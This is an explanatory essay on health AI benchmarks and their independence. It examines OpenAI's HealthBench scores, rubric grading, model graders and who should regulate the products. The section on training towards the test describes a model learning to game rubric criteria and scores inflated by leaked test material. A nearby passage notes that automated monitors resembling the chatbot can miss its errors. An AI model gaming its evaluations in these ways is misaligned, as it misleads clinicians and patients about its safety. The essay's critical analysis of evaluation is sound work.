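# Self-regulation and external regulation of AI in healthcare: can companies' own safety benchmarks be trusted?

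## Who tests health AI, and what a safety benchmark is

Health AI is software that uses machine learning to inform medical decisions by doctors, nurses or patients. The companies that sell it publish evidence that it is safe, often a score on a test the company organised itself. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced one such score in November 2026. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reported that reviewers had rated 99% of the actions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model clinically safe, across 325 tasks in a simulated medical-records inbox. People disagree about how much weight hospitals, patients and governments should give such a score, and about who else should check the software.

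### Three kinds of product

Predictive tools have been in hospitals the longest. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software. It uses data from a patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that staff can check high-risk patients sooner. In a 2024 national survey, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI inside their records systems, up from 66% a year earlier. Most of these hospitals got at least some of it from their records-system supplier, and the most common use was to predict how an inpatient's illness would develop.

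Assistants for clinicians are newer and have spread much faster. The best known in the United States is OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' and nurses' clinical questions with references to the medical literature. In October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published the first large study of its use. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, OpenEvidence's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The study covered 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, and between 35% and 88% of their questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field, as reported in *When the answer will be there* (2026) on the medical blog Nonalgorithmic. This is a safety concern because a cardiologist asking about a skin disease, for example, is less likely to notice a wrong answer.

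Use is still growing. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December that the company was offering hospitals free system-wide deployment. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a November survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily.

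The public also gets health advice from chatbots, most obviously ChatGPT. More than 300 million people a week ask it about their health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and since July users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records to it. The weekly figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. These are OpenAI's own counts, but surveys also suggest that such use is common. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May and found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) describes an earlier poll, in which 32% had done so in the past year.

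*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that people use chatbots to understand lab results and to diagnose themselves. Nearly all of these users find the information helpful. That is weak evidence of safety, because people who could reliably spot bad medical advice would have less need to ask for advice. Some also have no clinician to catch a mistake. In KFF's polling, 19% of those who used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason.

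### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The simplest kind is a multiple-choice exam. Health benchmarks often use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of invented or adapted patient cases. For example, a vignette might describe a 58-year-old man who has had pressure in his chest for 40 minutes and asks whether to take an antacid.

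Test writers mark free-text replies to a case like this with a rubric, because no answer key can. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with points, that applies to one test case. For the man with chest pressure, the rubric might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, give 3 for asking whether he is short of breath, and take away 8 for advising him to try the antacid and wait. A reply that tells him to call an ambulance but asks nothing earns 10 of 13 possible points, or 77%. A reply that asks about his breathing and then recommends the antacid and waiting scores −5 points. The benchmark's headline score is typically an average over all its cases.

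How replies rank depends heavily on the points given to each criterion. If the rubric gave 3 points for the ambulance and 10 for a clear explanation of heartburn, the same replies would rank differently.

Grading is slow because a benchmark with thousands of cases and a dozen criteria for each needs tens of thousands of judgements every time a developer tests a new version. Many developers therefore use a model grader, an AI model that decides whether an answer meets a rubric's criteria. Doctors may still write the criteria. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and whose feedback becomes rubrics for tests such as HealthBench, the company's own health benchmark.

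Some safety figures come from tests that are not benchmarks in this strict sense. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, its version for medical professionals, the company's physician advisers tried it in 6,924 conversations during their daily work and rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Such conversations are closer to real practice than vignettes are, but a rival or sceptic cannot test another product on the same conversations and compare the results.

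Turning percentages back into counts also shows how uncertain they are. If the 99% for GPT-6 Astra refers to whole tasks, reviewers found about three unsafe ones among 325. With so few failures, sampling error alone means the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 2.7%. A hospital system that handles 10,000 such tasks a week could therefore get anywhere from about 20 to 270 unsafe results a week.

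External validation means testing a system on patients or cases other than those its developer used, whoever does the testing. Epic could externally validate its own sepsis model, for example, by testing it at a hospital whose records weren't used to build it. Local validation means a hospital testing a product on its own patients, both before and during use. An independent evaluation is one whose design, grading, funding and publication the developer does not control. A university group that reruns a developer's published cases, however carefully, has done neither an external validation nor a fully independent evaluation, because the developer supplied the cases and designed the test.

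### Five questions about independence

Independence comes in degrees, and the word alone tells a reader little. Five questions about any test bring out how much of it there is:

1. Who chose the cases?
2. Who wrote the criteria for a good answer?
3. Who did the grading?
4. Who paid?
5. Who decided whether to publish?

Control over any one of these can change a result. Whoever chooses the cases can unintentionally leave out the hard ones by picking situations that the product's designers already had in mind. Whoever decides on publication can withhold a bad result, and then the other four answers hardly matter.

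Pennic wrote that "independent reviewers" rated GPT-6 Astra's actions. Physicians designed the tasks, but OpenAI ran the evaluation and announced the outcome. OpenAI also set up a comparison of ChatGPT with human doctors. By the company's account, physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with the model's replies. The panel rated the newest model's replies higher. Using a separate panel is good practice because nobody graded their own work.

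The *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence was partly independent of the company. It measured use rather than safety, but the same questions about independence apply. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led it, the federal government funded it, and the journal decided to publish it. But *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary for Swiss doctors, points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the journal's publisher licenses content to the platform. These ties don't make the user counts wrong, but a reader might reasonably want more independence in a study of whether the answers were correct.

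One company can also use more outside testing for some risks than for others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, has separate headings for external evaluations of alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend) by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research. The headings in its health chapter are for HealthBench and a set of mental health benchmarks, and none mentions an outside evaluator.

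Outside organizations also rank health AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that OpenAI points to MedHELM, a medical evaluation from Stanford University that ranked OpenAI's models above others. Stanford controls that test, but OpenAI chooses which outside rankings to mention in its announcements, so a reader who learns of them only there still faces the fifth question.

A highly independent test can still be poor. For example, ten badly written vignettes from a university are worse evidence than a thousand well-written ones from a company.

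### Who sets the standard

Testing a product is separate from regulating it. Under self-regulation, the company or its industry sets the safety standard and judges whether the product meets it. Under external regulation, a public authority sets the standard, can demand evidence, and can keep a product off the market or penalise its maker.

Under external regulation, government scientists usually do not run the tests themselves. Drug companies conduct most of the trials that drug regulators review, but the regulators decide what the trials must show and can refuse approval. Academic researchers can run an independent evaluation, but if they find a serious fault, they can only publish it.

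Many arrangements are mixed. In the European Union, private firms known as notified bodies assess many medical devices against legal requirements. An industry group can write a standard that a government later makes compulsory. A hospital can refuse to buy a product until the vendor supplies certain evidence. A consumer protection agency can punish a company for lying about a test score without deciding what score is safe enough. The rules that apply to a product depend partly on whether the law counts it as a medical device.

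The British public seems to want regulators rather than companies to oversee AI. Ruani, in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, cites an Alan Turing Institute survey in which three-quarters of respondents held this view. The survey is evidence about whom people trust, but it doesn't show which arrangement catches more errors.

### Three questions about trust

Whether to trust a benchmark depends on three separate questions: whether the company reported the score honestly, whether the test measures safety, and whether the result applies to real patients.

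Even accurate numbers can mislead, so a company should test the version it sells and report the bad runs alongside the good ones. Percentage changes are also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. OpenAI reported in June that the share of ChatGPT's health responses flagged by its automated monitors for a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. That may well be real progress, but the rate could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, for example, and those are very different situations for a service with billions of health messages a week.

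A company can honestly report a benchmark score that measures something other than safety. Ruani describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt. It suggested sodium bromide, and weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. When his clinicians repeated the query, ChatGPT suggested bromide again, with no warning that it is toxic. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so a test of chemical knowledge might have passed the answer despite the missing warning. Ruani argues that exam-style accuracy scores do not pick up such omissions, and that the field has no agreed benchmark for preventing harm. Contamination can also make a score misleading. If the test cases, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory more than medical judgement.

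How well a test result carries over to practice depends on how closely the test resembles actual use. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that medical exams became the usual test largely because they were easy to get, and that they do not represent the tasks people want the models to do. In a review mentioned in the same article, only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data. Raji's criticism of exams applies less to newer benchmarks, which have moved towards realistic conversations, but tests still differ from actual use. Physicians ask OpenEvidence about treatment more than twice as often as about diagnosis (33.1% of questions against 13.9%), while most published evaluations concern diagnosis and exam questions, according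 to *OpenEvidence*. Even a score on a realistic test is what medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the patient outcome that matters.

The answers to these questions can differ for a single product. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on a benchmark of 1,000 vignettes, 50 of them emergencies, and honestly reports that it passed 960. In 30 of the 40 failures, the chatbot told a patient with an emergency to wait. This is under-triage, advising less urgent care than the case requires, and a chatbot that does it in 30 out of 50 emergencies is dangerous even with an overall score of 96%. The benchmark did not measure safety because it counted every case equally. The company then writes a second benchmark made up only of emergencies and improves the chatbot, which then passes 49 out of 50. This benchmark does measure an important part of safety, but doctors wrote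 its vignettes and included every symptom that mattered. Real patients forget to mention symptoms such as a numb arm, and the chatbot does not ask about them, so the result does not carry over to real use.

People hold four main views on who should check health AI. Some would leave developers to test their own products and publish the results. Others want researchers with no stake in the product to design and run the tests. A third group wants a government regulator to set the standard, review the evidence and keep unsafe products off the market. A fourth would give the job to certifiers, professional bodies and the hospitals that use the products.

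## The case for letting developers test their own products

The company that builds a health chatbot has practical advantages in testing it. Its staff know which questions earlier versions got wrong, can see how people use the product, and have each new version before anyone else. A supporter of developer testing can accept that the company wants a good score and still think these advantages matter more, particularly if the company publishes its test for others to run. OpenAI is the most useful example because it has released two health benchmarks and regularly reports its models' scores on them.

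### What developers know and can afford

Access to real conversations is probably developers' biggest advantage. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Software then labelled the replacements that broke the company's content rules. From these results, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI predicted that rule-breaking replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of all replies, and that rule-breaking sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI also tried the method on the older model, whose real rates it already knew, and the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

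A university can't run this kind of test because it doesn't have the conversations. The method checks replies against OpenAI's rules rather than for medical accuracy, and OpenAI warns that the automatic labels may be imprecise for rare problems. Still, the company published an unfavourable result alongside a favourable one and gave the underlying rates for both.

Developers can also test parts of a product that outsiders never see separately. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests on the model without the filters that surround it in ChatGPT. If a model seems safe only because a filter catches its mistakes, patients are at risk whenever the filter fails, and someone with an ordinary account would struggle to tell that the model relies on the filter.

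Speed is another argument for developer testing. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, then the model for ChatGPT's free users, in March 2026, followed it with GPT-5.5 Instant in May, and replaced that model in August. By the time a year-long hospital trial was finished, most people would have stopped using the model it tested. An automated benchmark takes hours. A run of 250 conversations took about an hour in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of OpenAI's test for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software.

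Good tests also need a lot of doctors' time. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians checked rubrics against visit transcripts and patients' histories. They took a median of 18 minutes per case, and a second clinician repeated each check. At that pace, having two clinicians check the rubrics for 5,000 cases would take about 3,000 hours. OpenAI's physicians have reviewed over 700,000 model replies, which even at five minutes each would take about 58,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work for one doctor. Few academic groups could pay for close to that much physician time.

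A developer also has some interest in accurate tests, as well as in high scores, because its engineers use the scores to decide whether a new version is better than the last one. A test that gave every version a high score would be useless to them. The company could still keep an accurate test for its engineers and publish another that makes its models look better, so the argument is strongest for tests that a company both relies on internally and releases, as OpenAI does with HealthBench.

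### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 because, it said, many existing tests "do not reflect realistic scenarios", lack rigorous checking against doctors' opinions, or are already too easy for the best models (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*).

OpenAI built the test with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 simulated conversations about health, grouped under seven themes. The two largest are global health (22%), which concerns whether advice suits the care available where the user lives, and responding under uncertainty (21%). Emergency referrals account for 482 conversations, just under 10%.

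Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and accuracy for 33%. The rest concern awareness of context, clear communication and following the user's instructions. Safety is not a separate category, though criteria in the other categories can be relevant to it.

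The model being tested replies to each conversation. A grader model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then uses the conversation to check the reply against each criterion separately. A program adds up the points for the criteria met, including any negative points, and divides by the total positive points available.

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The combination can cause dangerous bleeding. An invented rubric for her question might have four criteria:

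| Criterion | Points | Did the reply meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | +9 | Yes | 9 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +6 | No | 0 |
| Suggests acetaminophen (paracetamol) instead, with a dose limit | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Tells her that some dose of ibuprofen is safe for her | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply scores 6 of 20 possible points, or 30%. Without the sentence about a safe dose of ibuprofen, it would have scored 14 points, or 70%.

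OpenAI now also adjusts HealthBench scores for length. Longer replies have more chances to meet criteria, so a model could otherwise raise its score by writing more, even when patients would prefer a short answer. OpenAI takes off 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. If the reply about ibuprofen had 3,000 characters, it would lose about 6 points and its final score would be 24%. The benchmark's headline figure is the average over all the conversations, and it can't fall below zero, although a single conversation's score can.

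The method depends on the model grader, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI checked by comparing its decisions with those of doctors. GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That's a sensible standard, since no grader can match all the doctors when the doctors disagree. OpenAI also released more than 60,000 examples in which physicians had judged whether a reply met a criterion, so anyone who distrusts GPT-4.1 can repeat the check or try another grader.

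OpenAI also had physicians answer the conversations. Without AI, their replies scored 13%. When they could work from replies by OpenAI's September 2024 models, they scored 31%, better than those models alone. With replies from the April 2025 models they scored 48%, while the models alone scored 49%, so the doctors no longer improved the scores. Doctors tend to write short replies, and a rubric with ten criteria, many of them about completeness, probably penalises brevity heavily, so the 13% is not a reliable measure of the quality of ordinary medical advice. OpenAI had not yet introduced its length adjustment when it made this comparison.

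### What publishing the test allows

OpenAI put HealthBench's conversations, rubrics and code online, so outsiders can check its scores more fully than most of the company's other health figures. Inspect Evals' contributors reran the test on six older models using a cheaper grader, GPT-4o mini, and in most cases a sample of 250 conversations. GPT-4o scored 32%, as OpenAI had reported, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22% rather than 16%, and o3 scored about 51% rather than 60%.

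In the reruns, the highest scores fell, the lowest rose, and the six models stayed in the same order. A less accurate grader would produce roughly this result, because its random mistakes pull every score towards the middle. The reruns support OpenAI's ranking of the models more than its exact percentages, but they are not full confirmation, because the grader and the sample both changed at once.

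Commercial testers also use the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models from many developers, runs both HealthBench and its successor for clinicians, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company decides for itself which models to test and what to publish. But the cases and rubrics are OpenAI's, and so are the graders, GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and GPT-5.4 for the newer test. If these graders favour the style of OpenAI's models, the reruns would reproduce that bias.

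Rivals can also use a public test to challenge the company that made it. About a week after OpenAI published its benchmark for clinicians, the health AI company Corti ran it and reported a better result than OpenAI's in *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench*. Corti was testing its own product, so its score needs the same scrutiny as OpenAI's. Still, OpenAI's decision to give competitors the test is some evidence that it didn't want a test only it could win.

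Publication has a cost, which is that any developer can now train on the test, deliberately or by accident.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians. The test has 525 conversations covering consultations about patients' care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Doctors wrote the conversations, and the scoring again uses rubrics.

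GPT-5.4 working inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while replies written by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* also gives scores for the models on their own: 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for xAI's Grok 4.2.

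Most of the lead over doctors came from the product rather than the model. GPT-5.4 by itself was 4.4 points ahead of the physicians, and the clinical workspace, which includes a search tool for medical literature, added another 10.9. The Decoder says it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. The comparison with rivals is also uneven, because their models had no equivalent workspace. Without the workspace, OpenAI's model led Anthropic's by only 1.1 points.

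OpenAI does not seem to have chosen the test cases to suit its own models. About a third came from red teaming, in which doctors tried to make the models fail, and OpenAI overrepresented the conversations that were hardest for its own models by a factor of 3.5.

This kind of selection puts the developer at a disadvantage. Two equally good chatbots, A and B, might each fail 20 cases out of 100, with 10 of those failures in common. If A's developer gives the cases A failed 3.5 times their normal weight, A's pass rate falls from 80% to 53%, while B's falls only to 70%. OpenAI's models came out ahead on a test biased against them in this way, which doesn't fit a simple charge of self-favouring. The rubrics or the grader may still favour OpenAI's models in some less obvious way, and choosing difficult cases doesn't rule that out.

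Outsiders can check some of these figures more easily than others. OpenAI published the conversations and rubrics, so anyone with access to GPT-5.4 and its rivals can reproduce the scores for the models alone. ChatGPT for Clinicians' score of 59.0 is harder to reproduce because OpenAI offers the product only to verified clinicians in the United States. Reproducing the physicians' 43.7 would mean recruiting doctors and paying them to answer hundreds of difficult questions.

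### Scores since GPT-5

OpenAI has since reported higher scores on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 in September, both without the clinical workspace. OpenAI first published incorrect values for GPT-6 Astra because of a misconfigured test, then corrected them on September 22 and noted the change at the top of the document.

The two system cards give these results, on a scale of 0 to 100:

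| Model | HealthBench before length adjustment | HealthBench after adjustment | HealthBench Professional after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.1 has the best HealthBench score in the table before the length adjustment and the worst after it. Its replies averaged more than 4,200 characters, compared with about 1,760 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could have left out reply length and advertised the higher score, so the adjustment is decent evidence of good faith.

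It also shows how much the results depend on a choice the developer makes. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the unadjusted HealthBench score fell by about six points, while the adjusted score rose by less than one point. So whether OpenAI's models improved on this test depends on how heavily one penalises long replies, and no penalty is obviously correct. The gains on HealthBench Professional, by contrast, are large on either method, with the unadjusted score rising from 51.0 to 68.2.

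OpenAI says the results are flat because HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where the remaining differences between models come mainly from inconsistent criteria and grading errors rather than the quality of the replies. The company recommends HealthBench Professional instead, partly because gains on that test have better predicted gains on its private tests.

Outsiders can't check the claim about private tests, but they can examine the noise ceiling, which seems worth doing. HealthBench Consensus, a part of HealthBench, uses only 34 types of criteria on which physicians strongly agreed. GPT-5 scored 95.6 on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.5. If the missing 4.5 points are grading errors, the lack of progress is nothing to worry about. But if some come from replies that missed something doctors agree is important, OpenAI's models have made no measurable progress on those failures in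 a year of releases. A team of doctors could find out by reading the failed replies.

### Ratings by doctors and checks on real conversations

Rubrics can miss qualities that a doctor would notice, so it helps that OpenAI also asks doctors to judge replies directly. In the June 2026 comparison, in which GPT-5.5 Instant outperformed human doctors and older models, the panel of doctors reviewed 3,500 replies for accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction-following, and usefulness for making a health decision.

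The panel also recorded specific failures, and the model's replies were less likely than the physicians' to miss warning signs or a needed referral, fail to ask for more information, or ignore the kind of health care available locally. These measures are closer to what people mean by safety than an overall preference is. The results also fit the argument that developers learn useful things by paying for doctors' time, because a multiple-choice exam would never show whether a chatbot asks the right follow-up question.

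An outsider can't rerun this comparison from the announcement, which describes the method but doesn't include the full set of conversations, replies and ratings. They would also need to know how OpenAI chose the "representative" conversations, and whether the panel could tell which replies came from a model, since doctors who recognise a chatbot's style may rate it more harshly or more leniently. Another group could have recruited its own panel and physicians, but it would have had to work quickly because OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant two months later.

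OpenAI's evidence from actual use is potentially the most valuable of all, but also the hardest to check. The 71% fall in flagged health replies, which OpenAI reported in June, comes from automated monitoring of real conversations. Such monitoring covers the questions people really ask, including badly worded ones that test writers would never think of. It can also detect a new problem soon after a release, when a benchmark with fixed cases might miss it.

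A fall in flags has several possible causes. OpenAI's interpretation is that the new model makes fewer errors, which is plausible because the fall coincided with the release of GPT-5.5 Instant. But people may also have started asking easier questions, or the new model's errors may be harder for the monitor to detect. If the monitor relies on an AI model similar to the chatbot, both could get some of the same facts wrong, and the monitor would miss those errors every time.

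Outsiders can't currently distinguish between these explanations because they don't have the conversations, and patients' privacy is a good reason not to publish them. OpenAI could still make the figure much more informative without releasing any of them, by publishing the rate of flagged replies at the start and end of the period and the results of a doctors' review of a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies. It already gives underlying rates for its forecasts about rule-breaking content, so this would not be a new kind of disclosure.

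## The case against relying on a developer's own benchmark

When OpenAI announced that ChatGPT for Clinicians had outscored doctors, Becker's, in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, noted that the company had built the benchmark and run its own models on it. A conflict of interest like this doesn't make a number wrong. The objection to developers' benchmarks needs an argument, which goes roughly like this:

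1. The developer makes choices about the test that change the score.
2. The developer gains from a high score.
3. Buyers and patients can't see those choices.
4. So the score alone is weak evidence that the product is safe.

### Testing the premises

Developers make choices that change benchmark scores, and unlike universities, they profit from the result. OpenAI's penalty for long replies by itself took 13 points off GPT-5.1's HealthBench score. Universities that write benchmarks face the same decisions and often make them badly. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Wang, Ma and colleagues present a 46-point checklist for medical benchmarks and criticize the whole field for weak clinical realism and missing safety measures.

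A developer can profit from publicising high scores, but its engineers need accurate ones. OpenEvidence publicised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, and Kucharski writes in *Benchmark bickering* that people shared it widely as evidence of the platform's ability. OpenAI, however, filled HealthBench Professional with conversations that were difficult for its own models. Outside testers have motives too, since a paper about a dangerous chatbot probably gets more attention than one about a safe chatbot.

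The argument that buyers can't see the choices behind a developer's benchmark is weakest for HealthBench, because anyone can read its conversations, rubrics and code, though few patients will read its 48,000 grading criteria. The argument is much stronger for ChatGPT for Clinicians' 99.6% safety figure, because OpenAI has not released the 6,924 conversations behind it. Even with an open test, outsiders don't know what the company trained its model on, how many ways of running the test it tried, or which results it didn't publish.

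A high score is weaker evidence of safety when developers' choices help unsafe products earn one. Suppose a hospital thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If 90% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones would earn a high score, a high score raises the hospital's confidence that the product is safe from 50% to 75%. If developers' choices let 70% of unsafe products earn a high score, the same score raises that confidence only to 56%. The score is still evidence of safety, but it is too weak to justify large purchases.

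A developer can publish benchmark scores that are too high even when everyone involved is honest. An engineer who sees a surprisingly low score will look for a bug in the test, but may not look for one when the score is pleasing. The team can therefore fix the errors that lower its scores and miss the errors that raise them.

### Which cases are in the test

*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, reports that a language model wrote most of HealthBench's conversations from situations that doctors had listed. OpenAI then filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and self-consistency. It filtered those in HealthBench Professional for quality, representativeness and difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. These filters are reasonable, but real patients contradict themselves,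 and filtering for self-consistency could easily remove the muddled stories that are hardest to answer safely.

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, counted what six public benchmarks contain, HealthBench among them. They started with 20,034 questions, removed 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals, and labelled the other 18,707 by topic, purpose and the patient's age. GPT-5.2 did most of the labelling. Two doctors checked a sample of 80 questions and judged 97% of the labels reasonable. The researchers then compared the questions with the reasons Americans visit a doctor's office:

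| Purpose | Share of benchmark questions | Share of office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Only 4.6% of the questions were about people over 65 and 6.4% about children. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2%, and text copied from medical records in 0.6%.

Office visits are an imperfect comparison, because people may take different problems to a chatbot than to a doctor. Two of the six benchmarks also lower the share for chronic conditions. They consist of 3,271 artificial questions about sleep and fitness data from wearable devices, and the researchers classed none of these questions as chronic care. Without these two benchmarks, the share rises to 6.7%, which is still very low.

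The most worrying gap is in questions about suicide. The researchers found 73 questions that mentioned suicidal thoughts, and 62 of these were posts from an online medical forum. Only nine came from HealthBench, the one benchmark of the six that simulates conversations with a chatbot. If a model went from full marks to zero on all nine, its HealthBench score would fall by only 0.18 points, which is too little to notice.

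Rajkomar and colleagues did not test whether models do worse on the rare kinds of question. All four work at Apple, which sells its own health products, but they released their labels and tools so that others can check the counts. We can learn almost nothing from a HealthBench score about how a chatbot treats suicidal users, because the benchmark includes so few of them. OpenAI also runs separate mental health tests, so this shortage doesn't mean the company ignores these users.

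### Whether the rubrics reflect good medicine

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (2025), the Kenyan researchers Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues criticise HealthBench's rubrics for relying on doctors' opinions about what a good answer contains, since medicine normally ranks expert opinion below clinical trials and systematic reviews. They argue that relying on opinion can build regional habits and individual doctors' quirks into the test. They also say that HealthBench covers neglected tropical diseases thinly and can conflict with local guidelines. They propose tying each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria with better evidence.

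This argument isn't based on measurements. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a framework for analysing who has the means to test AI, classes the work as a proposal because it involved no evaluation. Counts by Apple's researchers partly support the complaint about coverage. Across all six benchmarks, 39 questions concerned malaria and 25 concerned tuberculosis, though these diseases together kill more than 1.8 million people a year. In OpenAI's defence, it recruited doctors who had practised in 60 countries and made global health HealthBench's largest theme.

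The complaint about expert opinion looks weaker for OpenAI's newer test. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines and similar documents. After setting aside 150 criteria about non-medical matters such as formatting, they found a specific supporting passage for 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%. Another 67 had no relevant passage in the guideline, 28 contradicted the guideline, and 9 fell within an evidence gap acknowledged in the guideline. An AI model sorted the criteria, with manual checks, and Kaul and Khurshid allow for its mistakes by claiming support for only 86%.

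This is a good result for OpenAI, and it's more convincing because it comes from critics. Kaul and Khurshid think medical AI relies far too much on guidelines, which set general professional standards and don't record what happened to patients. One of their examples is an 87-year-old woman whose legs were swollen as a side effect of diltiazem. The furosemide she took for the swelling was worsening her potassium deficiency. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she improved. OpenEvidence, citing guidelines, recommended more furosemide. ChatGPT for Clinicians also missed the link between diltiazem and the swelling, although it suggested stopping diltiazem for a different reason.

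One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows how an answer could meet every criterion in a guideline-based rubric and still recommend the wrong treatment. Even if guidelines support every criterion, the rubric could give too few points to the one that would save the patient's life. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a competing benchmark, criticises HealthBench because people weighted its criteria without a transparent rationale.

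### Training towards the test

Developers can use rubrics for training as well as testing. A grader scores a model's practice replies, and the training makes high-scoring kinds more common. This improves the model as long as the criteria capture what patients need. But if asking about other symptoms usually earns points, a model may learn to ask every time. Its score would then rise even though its advice would be worse for someone like a man with crushing chest pain, who should be calling an ambulance.

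If the preferences of the doctors who wrote OpenAI's rubrics also shape a model's training, the model could become very good at pleasing those doctors without becoming safer for anyone else. Nobody seems to have published data on how much this has affected HealthBench scores.

The indirect evidence on whether OpenAI trains its models towards its own tests is mixed. HealthBench scores have barely moved since GPT-5, which suggests that OpenAI hasn't trained heavily towards that test. Scores on HealthBench Professional have risen quickly, and the largest jump came with GPT-5.6 Sol, about three months after OpenAI published the test. Either better models or training on similar material could explain that rise.

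Leakage of test material into training data is a cruder version of the same problem. Kaul and Khurshid report that developers tuned most of the medical models they surveyed on the practice portions of question sets, which are meant for that purpose. They don't measure leakage, but they call it a serious concern because papers, guidelines and test questions all borrow from one another.

Testers can measure how much a model's score depends on familiarity with the test by writing new cases after the model's training has ended. If the model scores 80 on the published cases and 70 on equally difficult new ones, about 10 points probably came from familiarity. Someone other than the developer would need to write the new cases and keep them secret.

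### When the grader comes from the same company

Grading is circular when the model that marks an answer shares its origins with the model that wrote it. If both wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, one recommends it and the other marks the recommendation correct. A grader may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which researchers call self-preference.

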